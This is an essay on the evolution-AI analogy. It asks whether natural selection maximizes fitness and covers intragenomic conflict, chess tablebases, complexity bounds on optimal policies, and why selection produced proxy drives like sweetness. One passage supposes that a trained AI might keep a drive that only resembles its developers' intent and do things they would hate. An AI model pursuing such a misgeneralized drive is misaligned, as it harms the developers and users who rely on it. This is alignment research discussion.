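On Birch's view, Yudkowsky can still say that selection shaped many human traits to promote fitness, but he has to argue for each trait separately and cannot assume that selection pushed human beings as a whole toward maximum inclusive fitness.

### Which quantity evolved behavior appears to maximize

Even animals that behave like maximizers may not appear to be maximizing inclusive fitness. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, model a population that lives in many small patches, where some of the young stay in the patch they were born in and others leave. They call a behavior uninvadable if every rare alternative to it dies out. They ask whether uninvadable behaviors are the ones individuals would choose if each were pursuing a particular goal.

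Their first candidate is inclusive fitness as textbooks often describe it, which is an animal's own fitness plus its neighbors' fitness weighted by relatedness. An animal with this goal would choose a behavior that no mutant can invade, provided that the effects of its actions do not depend on what its neighbors do and that the behavior does not alter relatedness. Otherwise, it may not. In one example, two animals share each patch, and the more each one does of something, the less the other gains by doing it. If few of the young move away, an animal with the textbook goal would not choose the uninvadable behavior. In another example, where each animal's action makes the other's more rewarding, an animal with this goal would also choose a behavior that a mutant can invade.

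An individual's goal can fail in this way because a gene's success depends on how often its carriers live beside other carriers over many generations, and the behavior the gene causes can affect how often they do. An uninvadable behavior does maximize the average fitness of a gene's carriers over the whole existence of their line in a patch. But this average is a property of a gene over generations, and Lehmann and colleagues found no simple and general way to turn it into a goal for an individual.

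Lehmann and colleagues did find such a goal for weak selection, when behavior only slightly affects survival or the number of young. Animals then act as if they valued three things: their own payoff, the payoff they would get if others in the group behaved as they do, and their advantage over their neighbors. If each patch holds two adults, one of which dies at a time, and half of the young move away, the formulas give these three things weights in the ratio 6:3:1.

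The rivalry term disappears when relatives interact and then scatter widely. Animals then act as if they were maximizing *r* times the payoff they would get if their relative behaved as they do, plus (1 − *r*) times the payoff they get given what the relative actually does.

We can apply this to Hawks and Doves by letting each animal play Hawk some of the time. An animal that plays Hawk with probability *y* against relatives that do so with probability *x* averages 5 + *y* − *x* − 2*xy* offspring. If its relatives also played Hawk with probability *y*, it would average 5 − 2*y*<sup>2</sup>. It therefore acts as if it were maximizing *r*(5 − 2*y*<sup>2</sup>) + (1 − *r*)(5 + *y* − *x* − 2*xy*). At equilibrium the best *y* equals *x*, which gives *x* = (1 − *r*)/(2 + 2*r*). Unrelated animals play Hawk half the time and average 4.5 offspring, while full siblings play Hawk one time in six and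 average about 4.94.

These results are another reason to doubt the phrase "very exact, very simple". The quantity that is exact under strong selection belongs to genes, and the simpler goals for individuals apply only under special conditions. However, an animal that pursued any of the goals Lehmann and colleagues consider would be much closer to wanting fitness than most people are. The differences between these goals cannot explain why people want sugar and status instead.

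### Sotala's argument that fitness is not the target

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, denies that evolution was optimizing for fitness. Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light color. In a group of 100 moths, the gene variant for lightness starts at 60% of the copies. Sotala lets all of the light moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The variant rises to 67.5%, and its fitness is about 1.4 times that of the variant for darkness. But Sotala was choosing moths for their color, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly that choice favored the light ones. The arithmetic would be the same if birds had done the choosing. *Concepts of fitness and selection* takes a similar view of four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that one can state the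 basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Sotala also argues that the traits selection favors keep changing, and that these changes sometimes reverse. Soot from factories made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see than light ones, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to light moths.

In another example, some bacteria make both a toxin and an antidote to it. Making them takes energy, but while most other bacteria have no antidote, the benefit of killing competitors outweighs this. Once all the survivors are immune, the toxin no longer kills competitors, and bacteria that stop producing it outgrow those that still do. When the toxin has become rare, the antidote wastes energy too, and selection removes it. The population is then defenseless, so making both is an advantage again and the cycle restarts. Selection favors making the toxin at some stages and not making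 it at others, so it can't be consistently pushing the bacteria toward either.

One commenter on the post agrees that "fitness is the objective" is loose shorthand but thinks the moth-breeding case differs from the natural one. A breeder chooses a color and lets moths of that color have more offspring. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths have more offspring, and this in turn determines the population's color. The commenter therefore thinks survival and reproduction are closer to what natural selection optimizes than any color is.

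This reply seems right, because the rule that variants leaving more copies become more common explains both changes in the moths and every stage of the bacterial cycle, which no fixed preference for a trait would. But it supports Yudkowsky only on the point that the criterion is constant, and a constant criterion need not produce a desire for fitness.

The commenter compares this to AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go against versions of itself. A tactic that wins against weak opponents stops earning rewards once the opponents learn to counter it, even though the program is always rewarded for winning. Sotala answers that AlphaGo's rewards consistently shaped it toward winning positions, whereas evolution gave people many separate motives, and wanting surviving children is only one of them. It is a separate question whether developers' ability to hold a training criterion constant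 matters for AI.

### The reply from abstract drives

Sotala distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the argument from evolution. Sotala accepts the weak version, which is that a behavior can outlast its original purpose, so an AI trained to pursue a goal in one setting may not pursue it in another. The strong version is that human behavior now has almost nothing to do with what evolution selected for, so we should expect an AI to depart from its training goal until that goal is practically unrecognizable. Sotala thinks the strong version depends on evolution having had a single consistent objective, and also thinks that people still mostly want what their ancestors wanted.

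The commenter replies that the weak argument is enough to support the worry about AI. Drives differ in how closely they specify behavior. A drive to breathe hardly differs from breathing, but people have to work out how to act on curiosity or the fear of death. When circumstances or knowledge change, the same abstract drive can lead to completely different actions. For almost all of history, nobody could try to eradicate a disease, but once people learned how diseases spread, they eliminated smallpox without needing any new drive. The commenter concludes that the danger requires only abstract drives, whether or not the process that created them had one fixed objective.

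Sotala grants that old drives can produce new behavior but points out that people of the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease. If an AI extended its drives to new situations in a similar way, we would probably be happy with the result. The smallpox example does little to show that an AI's behavior would become harmful. But people approve of ending smallpox partly because they share the drives behind it, so the example is also limited as reassurance. If training gave an AI a drive that only resembled what its developers wanted, the AI could keep following that drive and still do things they would hate.

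The commenter's version is compatible with what Birch, Lehmann and colleagues, and Sotala say about maximization, since it does not depend on selection having maximized anything. It keeps the warning that a drive can outlast the conditions in which it served its purpose. But it does not support the further claim that selection failed to instill even a very simple objective, because it drops the assumption that selection had one.

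## Do the genes within one organism share an objective?

Relatedness can differ from one gene to another within the same body, though the debate about maximization mostly treats an organism as having one inclusive fitness. When relatedness differs, a change in a trait can make one gene more common and another rarer, so selection on the two genes pushes the trait in opposite directions. Biologists call this intragenomic conflict.

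In *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, Gardner and Ubeda (2017) define conflict between an organism's genes by calculating inclusive fitness separately for each gene. Two genes conflict over a trait if each would spread best under a different version of it. They use genes' "agendas" as shorthand, and note that scraps of nucleic acid do not literally have agendas.

Their examples compare genes on a male's X chromosome with genes on his ordinary (non-sex) chromosomes. His X came from his mother and goes only to his daughters. An ordinary gene could have come from either parent, and each of his children has an even chance of inheriting it. The table gives the highest cost, as a fraction of the benefit, at which selection on each gene favors the trait.

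| Trait of the male | Ordinary gene | Gene on the X |
|---|---|---|
| Helps his mother's other children, who have different fathers | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Cares for his daughters | 1/2 | 1 |
| Has an ornament that attracts both mates and predators | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Suppose that caring for daughters lowers a male's fitness by 3 units and raises theirs by 4. A gene on the X that causes this care gains 4 − 3 = 1, while an ordinary gene that causes it loses 3 − (4 × 1/2) = 1. A gene that produces the ornament in both sexes does harm in every body but brings a benefit only in males, and a gene on the X is in a male only a third of the time, because females have two X chromosomes. In each row, selection on the two genes conflicts only when the loss of fitness lies between the two thresholds. Otherwise, selection either favors the trait for both genes or opposes it for both.

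### Genes that take more than their share

Conflict can be more severe when a gene reaches more than the usual half of the offspring. This is called meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The best-known example is the *t*-haplotype, a block of linked genes that takes up about a third of one mouse chromosome. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the block, but the block produces a poison that makes the sperm without it swim less well. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) reports that such males pass the block to up to 90% of their offspring, while females pass it to half. In most variants, embryos with two copies die.

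We can work out how common the block should become. Let *x* be the fraction of adults that carry one copy, and *m* the fraction of a carrier male's offspring that inherit it from him. Assume that the population is large, mating is random, and one copy does not affect survival. Then a fraction *x*/2 of eggs and *mx* of successful sperm carry the block, so *mx*<sup>2</sup>/2 of embryos get two copies and die. The fraction of embryos with exactly one copy is

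(*x*/2)(1 − *mx*) + *mx*(1 − *x*/2) = *x*(1/2 + *m* − *mx*).

At equilibrium, carriers make up the same fraction *x* of the surviving embryos as of their parents:

*x*(1/2 + *m* − *mx*) = *x*(1 − *mx*<sup>2</sup>/2).

Dividing by *x* and rearranging gives (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> = (1 − *m*)/*m*, so

*x* = 1 − √((1 − *m*)/*m*).

If transmission is fair, *m* is 1/2 and *x* is 0, so selection removes the lethal block. If *m* is 0.9, the square root is 1/3 and two thirds of adults are carriers. Manser and colleagues report the same fraction for the standard model. The fraction of embryos that die is then 0.9 × (2/3)<sup>2</sup>/2, or one fifth. Selection thus raises the share of embryos lost to this cause in each generation from zero to 20%, because a rare block multiplies by about 1.4 per generation and nearly all of its early carriers have healthy young.

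When both parents are carriers, the model predicts that *m*/2, or 45%, of their embryos die. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* measured a 40% reduction in litter size, from about seven pups to four, and found no sign that the parents made up for the loss.

But the block is much rarer in the wild than the model predicts. It usually makes up 5–15% of the copies of its chromosome region, so 10–30% of adults carry it. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, give a similar range of 0 to about 30%. Manser and colleagues think this is because female mice often mate with more than one male, and a carrier's sperm do badly against another male's. They followed mice in a barn near Zurich for five and a half years and saw the block decline, even though females that carried it lived longer than those without it. In their model,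 a carrier's lower count of working sperm is not enough to explain this, since it reduces the share of carriers by only about 20% even if every female mates twice. The remaining sperm must also be worse. Experiments seem to confirm this. Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, cite mating experiments in which carriers sired only 11% of the young when competing with a normal male.

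Runge and Lindholm also found that young mice carrying the block were 48% more likely than other mice to emigrate from the barn at average population densities. They then put 136 mice in outdoor enclosures that the mice could leave by swimming, and carriers were again more likely to leave. Leaving could help the block spread, because females in crowded places mate with more males. However, they did not find in the enclosure experiment that the effect depended on crowding, so this explanation is uncertain.

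Conflict is more extreme in the jewel wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. Its fertilized eggs normally become females, and its unfertilized eggs become males with only their mother's chromosomes. Some males carry a small extra chromosome called PSR, for "paternal sex ratio". PSR passes to new wasps only through sperm, so a daughter couldn't pass it on. *Transcriptome Profiling of Nasonia vitripennis Testis Reveals Novel Transcripts* describes how, after a sperm with PSR fertilizes an egg, the father's other chromosomes clump together and stay behind when the egg divides. The egg is left with its mother's chromosomes and PSR, so it develops into a male that can pass PSR on.

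The father therefore transmits PSR and none of his other genes. A count of his offspring would include these sons, but they do nothing to spread his ordinary genes. *Genome Silencing and Elimination* describes PSR as present only at low levels in natural populations.

### Genes from the mother and genes from the father

Two genes can also conflict when both have a fair chance of reaching every offspring, because an organism's relatives are often related to it through only one parent. The biologist David Haig has used this conflict to explain genomic imprinting, in which a chemical mark leaves a gene active only if it came from the mother, or only if it came from the father.

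Kotler and Haig (2018), in *The tempo of human childhood*, consider a child that gives its mother a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself. The mother certainly has the gene copy she gave the child, so *r* is 1 for that copy. Selection on a gene that is active only when inherited from the mother therefore favors helping whenever *b* > *c*. The father's copy did not come from her, so *r* is 0, and selection on a gene that is active only when inherited from the father opposes helping however large *b* is. For a gene that acts the same way whichever parent it came from, *r* averages 1/2, so selection favors helping when *b* > 2*c*. The calculation assumes that helping the mother does not benefit the father, as when her other children have different fathers.

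Growth in the womb is the standard example. In mice, the father's copy of *Igf2*, the gene for insulin-like growth factor 2, is active and makes the fetus grow. Only the mother's copy of *Igf2r*, the gene for a receptor that counteracts the growth factor, is active. Deleting *Igf2* stunts the fetus and deleting *Igf2r* makes it grow too large, according to *Cellular Functions of Genetically Imprinted Genes in Human and Mouse*. This fits Haig's theory, since a larger fetus takes more resources from a mother whose later young may have another father.

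The example applies only partly to people. Our primate ancestors lost the imprinting of the receptor gene, as *Evolution of Placental Hormones* points out, but humans still use only the father's copy of *IGF2*. Kotler and Haig describe a family with a mutation that disables *IGF2*. Children who inherited the mutation from their fathers grew poorly in the womb, while those who inherited it from their mothers grew normally.

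Haig's theory also explains why one copy goes completely silent. Suppose that selection on the father's copy favors a total of 10 units of growth factor, and selection on the mother's copy favors 6. The mother's copy evolves to make less and the father's to make more, until the mother's makes none and the father's makes all 10. Rival explanations of imprinting exist, including that it helps traits of mother and offspring evolve to fit each other, but Haig's is the most widely accepted.

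Many genes affect growth, however, so the side that prevails at one of them does not by itself determine how much a fetus grows. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* (Kennedy and Higginson, 2025) models a fetus that shares its mother's resources with a later sibling. Each extra unit of resources benefits a fetus less than the last, and the share that best spreads a gene in the first fetus is 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is that gene's relatedness to the sibling. If the sibling has a different father, the best share is 2/3 for genes from the mother and all of the resources for genes from the father. Genes on each side can evolve stronger effects, but this increasingly risks damaging the fetus.

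In this model the fetus gets 4/5 of the resources if damage to it frees nothing for the sibling. An unimprinted gene has an average *r* of 1/4 to a half-sibling, so its best share is also 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5. The conflict therefore does some harm but doesn't move the fetus's share away from that optimum. If the sibling can recover everything that a damaged fetus leaves unused, the fetus gets 3/4. Gardner and Ubeda make a similar point more generally. They show that averaging the interests of the two parents' genes gives the individual's own optimum, so conflict moves a trait away from it only if one side wins.

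### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested why organisms look well designed despite conflicts among their genes. A gene that distorts the organism for its own benefit harms most of the other genes. Because these are far more numerous, one of them is likely to mutate in a way that suppresses it. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, in which the majority outvotes a small "cabal".

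Scott and West (2019) modelled this in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. A distorting gene reduces its carriers' offspring by a fraction *c* but is passed to (1 + *t*)/2 of those that remain, and it spreads if *c* < *t*(1 − *c*). A suppressor spreads if it reduces its carriers' offspring by less than the distortion does. For example, a distorter that reduces offspring by 20% and is passed to 75% of the rest has a *t* of 0.5. It spreads, because 0.2 is less than 0.4. A suppressor that reduces offspring by 1% can then spread too, and the distorter loses its advantage and disappears. A distorter that reduces offspring by less than 1% would not be suppressed, but it would do little harm. Selection also tends to make distorters stronger, which makes a suppressor more likely to spread.

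Suppressors take time to appear, so Scott and West also estimated the average distortion over long periods. If a fraction *θ* of genes benefits from a distortion, and distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average is about *θ*/(1 − *θ*) of what an unsuppressed distorter would cause. They put *θ* at about 0.04 for the genes in women that would gain from having more daughters than sons, so the average distortion would be about 4% of the unsuppressed level.

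One example of such suppression occurs in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. A gene called *Dox* on the X chromosome disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. According to Presgraves and colleagues, biologists rarely see this happen, because a gene on another chromosome silences *Dox*.

The *t*-haplotype is harder to reconcile with Leigh's argument. Biologists think it has existed for 1.5 to 2 million years, yet Manser and colleagues report that its suppressors seem rare in wild mice. Scott and West exclude drivers of this kind from their model because they gain by disabling rival sperm, not by changing a trait of the organism. That is reasonable for a model of traits, but the model therefore does not explain why a fifth of embryos could die. And if the *t*-haplotype does make mice emigrate for its own benefit, it also distorts a trait.

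We also don't know how common drive is. Presgraves and colleagues expect to find much more of it, because it is easy to miss when it is weak, suppressed, or present in every member of a population. The suppressed cases would support Leigh, since the rest of the genome has already stopped those drivers.

For most traits, though, there seems to be a strong case that an organism's genes share nearly the same objective. Gardner and Ubeda conclude that unimprinted genes on ordinary chromosomes, which make up most of the genome, have relatively little scope for conflict with one another. In November 2026 Wild and West still called the idea that organisms appear designed to maximize fitness "an incredibly useful approximation".

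Conflict therefore weakens Yudkowsky's claim only a little. The selection criterion is the same for every gene, since PSR and the *t*-haplotype spread by leaving more copies, just as a gene for better eyesight does. But this criterion does not define a single goal for the organism. A full description of inclusive fitness must also specify which genes' copies count, for example those of an unimprinted gene on an ordinary chromosome.

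### Could conflict explain a taste for sugar or status?

There is evidence that conflict affects appetite. *Why and How Imprinted Genes Drive Fetal Programming* reports that genes active only when they come from the father increase an infant's appetite and ability to suck, as Haig's theory predicts. People who lack a working set of such genes on chromosome 15 have Prader–Willi syndrome, whose best-known symptom is overeating. In *Calorie seeking, but not hedonic response, contributes to hyperphagia*, Davies, Humby and colleagues (2015) studied mice with a similar defect and traced their overeating to a stronger pursuit of calories rather than greater enjoyment of food.

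These findings concern how strongly an animal seeks food and from whom, not why it wants food instead of fitness. An ancestor who found ripe fruit was more likely to survive and reproduce, which helped spread the genes it had inherited from both parents. Selection on nearly the whole genome would have favored a liking for sweetness, so we don't need to explain that liking by a few genes that spread at the expense of the rest.

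The evidence on status is weaker. Male mice without a working paternal copy of the imprinted gene *Grb10* are less likely to back down when they meet another male in a narrow tube, which researchers first took as a sign of social dominance. *Detailed analysis of paternal knockout Grb10 mice suggests effects on stability* instead links the gene to how stable the animals' social behavior is. Even if imprinted genes affect dominance, high rank probably helped ancestral males have more offspring, which would have spread genes from both of the males' parents.

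Conflict between genes also cannot explain why so few men compete to donate to sperm banks. A donor's child is as likely to inherit a gene he got from his mother as one he got from his father, so selection on either set of genes would favor donating.

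## Why can a short objective call for complicated behavior?

Natural selection applies the same criterion to every species, but the behavior it favors differs enormously. A bacterium spreads its genes partly by swimming toward sugar, and a monkey partly by siding with the right animals in a fight.

A policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, can be billions of times longer than the objective it achieves. Deriving the policy from the objective also takes computation, and neither length is enough to work out how much.

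### Chess rules and chess tables

The rules of chess and the aim of checkmate fit on a page, or in a very small program. Toledo Gutiérrez's *Toledo Atomchess Game* presents a 779-byte program that can castle and capture en passant, though it promotes pawns only to queens. It searches three half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn. ChessBase's *The world's smallest chess engines* lists two programs under two kilobytes that play by all the rules.

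Perfect play takes far more space to write down. Programmers have computed it for endings with few pieces and stored the results in "tablebases", which give the outcome of every position when both sides play their best. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports that the tables for seven pieces (counting the kings) fill 18.4 terabytes. That is about 24 billion times the size of Toledo Gutiérrez's program, even though the tables use only about 0.35 bits for each of their 424 trillion positions. In one position, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture.

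Each additional piece makes the tables much larger. Lichess' *Op1* describes 63 tebibytes of tables that cover only 1.3% of eight-piece positions. Ronald de Man, who designed the seven-piece tables, estimated in May 2026 that a full eight-piece set would take 1.5 to 2 petabytes (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, posted as syzygy).

Yet a short program can generate all of these tables by working backwards. It starts with every position in which one side is checkmated. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until no more positions change, then counts the unmarked positions as draws. When a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in the tables for fewer pieces. The seven-piece tables took five months to generate on two machines, one of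 which could run 384 threads.

The tables' description length, in the strict sense, is therefore no greater than the length of the program that generates them. The 18.4 terabytes are the storage needed to look up an answer at once instead of computing for months.

Searching every possible chess game from the opening position would take far too long. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 moves has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible continuations. A machine that examined a million of them per second would need about 10<sup>106</sup> years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10<sup>90</sup>", which is true but far lower than his own estimate implies.) A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries.

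Other games with short rules are easy. The aim of Nim is about as short as the aim of chess, but a player can learn the perfect policy in a few minutes. Players take turns removing matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. In the method Shannon describes, a player writes the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against good play. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, which have two ones in each column, so the player about to move is in a losing position.

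### A limit on the length of the best policy

With unlimited computation, the best policy needs no more bits than the objective, the environment and a search procedure together. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves a bound that we can write as

K(best policy) ≤ K(objective) + K(environment) + K(*t*) + *c*.

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, *t* is the number of steps over which rewards count, and *c* is a constant that does not depend on the environment. Hernández-Orallo treats the objective as part of the environment, but describing the two separately adds very little.

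The bound can be proved by constructing a policy from a program that contains a full description of the environment and the objective. The program simulates every sequence of actions the agent could take for *t* steps, adds up the rewards for each, and picks the sequence with the highest total. The search code is the same in every environment, so its length is the constant *c*. A shorter program might behave just as well, but the shortest one cannot be longer than this. *Jelly Bean World* (2020), which describes a simulated world for testing learning programs, proves a similar bound with a policy that searches again before each action.

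For chess, the bound is a few kilobytes. One of ChessBase's tiny programs would play perfectly if it searched every possible game to the end and had the time and memory to finish.

The best policy can be far shorter than this upper bound. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, an environment produces an unpredictable stream of symbols and rewards the agent for repeating each one. The environment and the record of the agent's actions both take many bits to describe, but the policy is just to copy each symbol.

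### Why the bound gives an animal little help

An animal could not run the program in the proof. If it had to choose between two actions 100 times, it would have to compare about 10<sup>30</sup> sequences, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Hernández-Orallo notes that the bound can fail if the measure of complexity accounts for computing time.

Natural selection could perhaps do the calculation over millions of years and give the animal only the result, if the result is easy to write down. Many hard puzzles, such as coloring a map with three colors, have solutions that are easy to write down once found, but some problems do not. Allender, Arora and colleagues, in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, describe a questioner who has limited computing power and tosses coins to choose questions. An agent answers,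 and gets a reward only if the questioner ends up convinced. The questioner's rules are short, and the reward depends on a single bit.

Allender and colleagues prove, under a widely believed assumption about computation, that for some of these problems no circuit achieves even a thousandth of the best possible reward if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the rules. The short policy from Hernández-Orallo's proof still exists, but it is far too slow to use. Allender and colleagues designed their problems to be hard, and animals may never face one like them. Still, their result means that neither a short objective nor a very long time to prepare guarantees a good policy that fits in a brain.

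Animals also lack the exact description of the environment that the program in the proof contains. A chess player can see the whole board and knows what every move will do, but a young monkey does not know which plants are poisonous or which neighbors will help it. It has to spend part of its life finding out. If it started with a wrong description, even a perfect search could lead it to the wrong action.

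One can model limited brains by penalizing a learner for how closely its actions depend on its situation. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by subtracting *β* times the mutual information between situations and actions from the reward. Mutual information is the average number of bits an action reveals about the situation.

Suppose a monkey has two possible allies, each equally likely to be the stronger one on a given day. Backing the stronger ally is worth 1, and backing the other is worth 0. A monkey that always backs the same ally gets 1/2 on average and uses no information. A monkey that always backs the stronger one gets 1 and uses one bit. The second rule is better only if *β* is less than 1/2.

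A policy slightly worse than the best one may be much shorter. Hernández-Orallo illustrates this with an imaginary environment where the best policy has a complexity of 30 and another with a complexity of 14 does almost as well. A creature with little time or memory might do better with the shorter one.

### Bacteria and monkeys

Selection's criterion is the same for every species, so it cannot explain why one species needs a longer policy than another. The difference has to come from the environment, which in Hernández-Orallo's bound includes the other agents. Here the environment also has to include what the animal's own body can do.

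The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in nearly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that turn it in a random new direction. It compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago and tends to delay its next tumble if the concentration is rising. It therefore drifts toward the sugar, although it has no map and cannot steer. Its path is long and tangled, but the rule can be stated in a sentence because a single measurement gives the bacterium most of the information it needs about where to swim.

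A monkey choosing allies has no such measurement. A group of 20 monkeys contains 190 pairs. If each pair can be friendly, hostile or indifferent, recording the state of the group on one day takes about 300 bits, or somewhat fewer if friends of friends tend to be friends. Settling the six open decisions in the definition of fitness took only about 12 bits. A table listing the best ally for every possible state of the group would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> entries.

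These 300 bits go out of date as animals grow up, quarrel and die, and are useless in the next valley. A full description of the environment would also have to cover food, predators, parasites and weather, which vary by species and place. Almost all of the total in the bound therefore comes from the environment rather than the objective.

A monkey's genome could not contain the right choice of ally for every group the monkey might be born into, but it can produce a brain that learns who is friendly with whom. The policy a monkey inherits can be much shorter than the one it follows as an adult, because it learns the rest from experience.

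### What behavior reveals about an objective

Complicated behavior does not show that an objective is complex. Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes someone who wants chocolate from a supermarket. They need to drive there, which means opening the car, so they put their keys in their pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop, they no longer have a reason to drive there, though they still want chocolate as much as before. An observer who took each step for a separate desire would wrongly conclude that this person values keys and open car doors for their own sake.

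For the same reason, the variety of human behavior is weak evidence that human values need a long description. A person with one simple aim would also have to cook, make friends and learn a trade. Arbital's argument for the complexity of value avoids this problem because it relies on which outcomes people would reject, not on how elaborately they behave. The chocolate example doesn't show that human aims are simple, either. People may have many separate wants, but showing this requires evidence other than the number of things they do.

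A short objective can be very hard to pursue. An ancestor who wanted only inclusive fitness would have had to work out that fruit, sleep and allies all contribute to it, and how much of each to give up for the others. Reproducing a list of a million random digits is a much longer objective, but it is easy for someone who has the list in front of them, because they only have to copy it.

### How selection scores behavior

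Natural selection does not require an organism to do any of this reasoning. A bacterium with a slightly better rule for tumbling finds more food and divides more often, and its descendants inherit the rule. The bacterium never has to represent or estimate how many descendants it will have.

Calculating how well one will do can even be harder than doing well. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a game that begins with a row of zeros and ones. Each move flips two of the digits, and the player earns a reward only when every digit is zero. From any starting row, no policy does better than repeatedly flipping the first two ones. From 01101100, this takes two moves.

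To predict whether the policy will succeed, however, one must know whether the number of ones is even. A small circuit with a fixed number of layers can find the first two ones, but it cannot determine whether the total is even for long rows. Any ordinary computer can count the ones, so the prediction is hard only for a very limited device. But an animal's nervous system is limited too, and selection could favor the flipping rule in an animal that could not make the prediction.

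Feng and Zhong (2023) prove a more general result of this kind in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*. They construct problems in which shallow circuits can represent the rules and the best policy but cannot calculate the best achievable reward. They also construct problems in which the rules are simple but the best policy is hard to represent.

An animal with an inherited policy is like a chess player with a tablebase, who can win by looking up moves without knowing what checkmate is. The animal's policy is much rougher than a tablebase, because selection can only compare variants that happen to arise, in situations that ancestors met. Both can also become outdated. If the rules of chess changed so that stalemate counted as a win, a programmer would have to alter only a few lines of the program that generates the tables, but the player's tables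 would be wrong until the program had run again.

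## Why did selection build drives for food, sex and status instead of a desire for fitness?

Evolution gave people separate desires for food, sex and status, which is puzzling because a single desire for fitness would seem to cover all three.

### Executing adaptations

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it did a particular job for an organism's ancestors. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argues that this is a claim about the past, so the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone reproduce now. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, take the same view of behavior in general, writing that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". They think people miss this because selection resembles goal-seeking. Both work through feedback, though selection adjusts designs over many generations and a brain that seeks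 warmth adjusts behavior over minutes, so people can easily assume that the two processes have the same goal.

Some biologists have thought that animals pursue something close to fitness. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the varied behavior within a species might come from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Animals often change their behavior to suit their circumstances, which supports this view, but Tooby and Cosmides reply that a fixed rule can produce such changes. For example, a cleaner fish typically starts life as a female and becomes a male when it is the largest fish in its group. It only needs to compare sizes, not estimate how many young it would have as each sex.

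The two views imply different behavior when a cue is misleading. People seem to lose sexual interest in anyone they lived with closely in the first years of life, who for most of our ancestors would have been a brother or sister. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, and as adults they were not sexually interested in one another. Someone trying to have as many children as possible, who knew that these companions were not relatives, would have had no reason to rule them out. One could propose a hidden fitness benefit to avoiding them, but Tooby and Cosmides point out that one can always invent such a benefit.

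Animals have to rely on cues because selection can only build detectors for things that bodies can sense. Symons gives the example of men's attraction to young women. Selection could only have built mechanisms that respond to features that reliably accompanied age over a long period, perhaps skin texture, because bodies can't sense age itself. Fitness is even harder to detect. Symons follows Grafen in defining it as the number of offspring that a given design of animal will produce on average. An animal that counted its own young would still not know its fitness, because the count depends partly on luck.

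In Margie Profet's account of pregnancy sickness, which Symons cites, disgust responds to a cue for harm rather than to the harm itself. A woman in early pregnancy cannot perceive that a plant toxin is harming the embryo, but toxic foods often taste bitter or pungent. Profet argues that these tastes become disgusting to pregnant women during the months when the embryo's organs are forming.

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, defend the further claim that the mind needs specialized machinery for different kinds of problem, because each kind has its own standard for a good choice. Sweetness, for example, helps in choosing fruit but not mates. Standards do differ in this way, but a single desire can also call for many kinds of behavior, as it did for the shopper who wanted chocolate. A creature that wanted only fitness could use one standard for fruit and another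 for mates if it knew how each affected its fitness. The argument therefore depends on whether an ancestral animal could have had that knowledge in time to use it.

### A handful of grandchildren and thousands of meals

An organism that desired only fitness could hardly have learned from results how to achieve it. Suppose a woman learns what to eat only from the number of grandchildren she has. In a stable population, she will have an average of two surviving children and four surviving grandchildren. If she eats twice a day for 50 years, she will eat 36,500 meals. She will have eaten most of them before her first grandchild is born, and she won't be able to tell from her grandchildren which meals made a difference.

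Suppose eating one fruit rather than another raises a person's average number of grandchildren from 4 to 4.4. If the variance in each case equals the average, as it does for many kinds of random count, the difference between a person on one diet and a person on the other has a standard deviation of √(4 + 4.4), or about 2.9. Someone learning from the number of grandchildren would have to compare about 210 lifetimes on each diet for the average difference of 0.4 to be twice its standard error. If she learned from sweetness instead, and the sweetness of the fruits differed by the same proportion with the same amount of noise, she would need about 210 mouthfuls of each, which she could eat in a week or two.

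An individual cannot tell from her own life which fruit leads to more descendants, but selection acts on thousands of lifetimes in every generation, so it can favor genes that give her a liking for the better fruit. That liking is useful from the first bite. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) make the same point in *Information, evolution and utility*, writing that trial and error is too slow for anyone to usefully learn how particular nutrients affect births. They credit Arthur Robson with showing that an agent that values only descendants has too small a sample to learn from, and that valuing intermediate goals reduces the problem.

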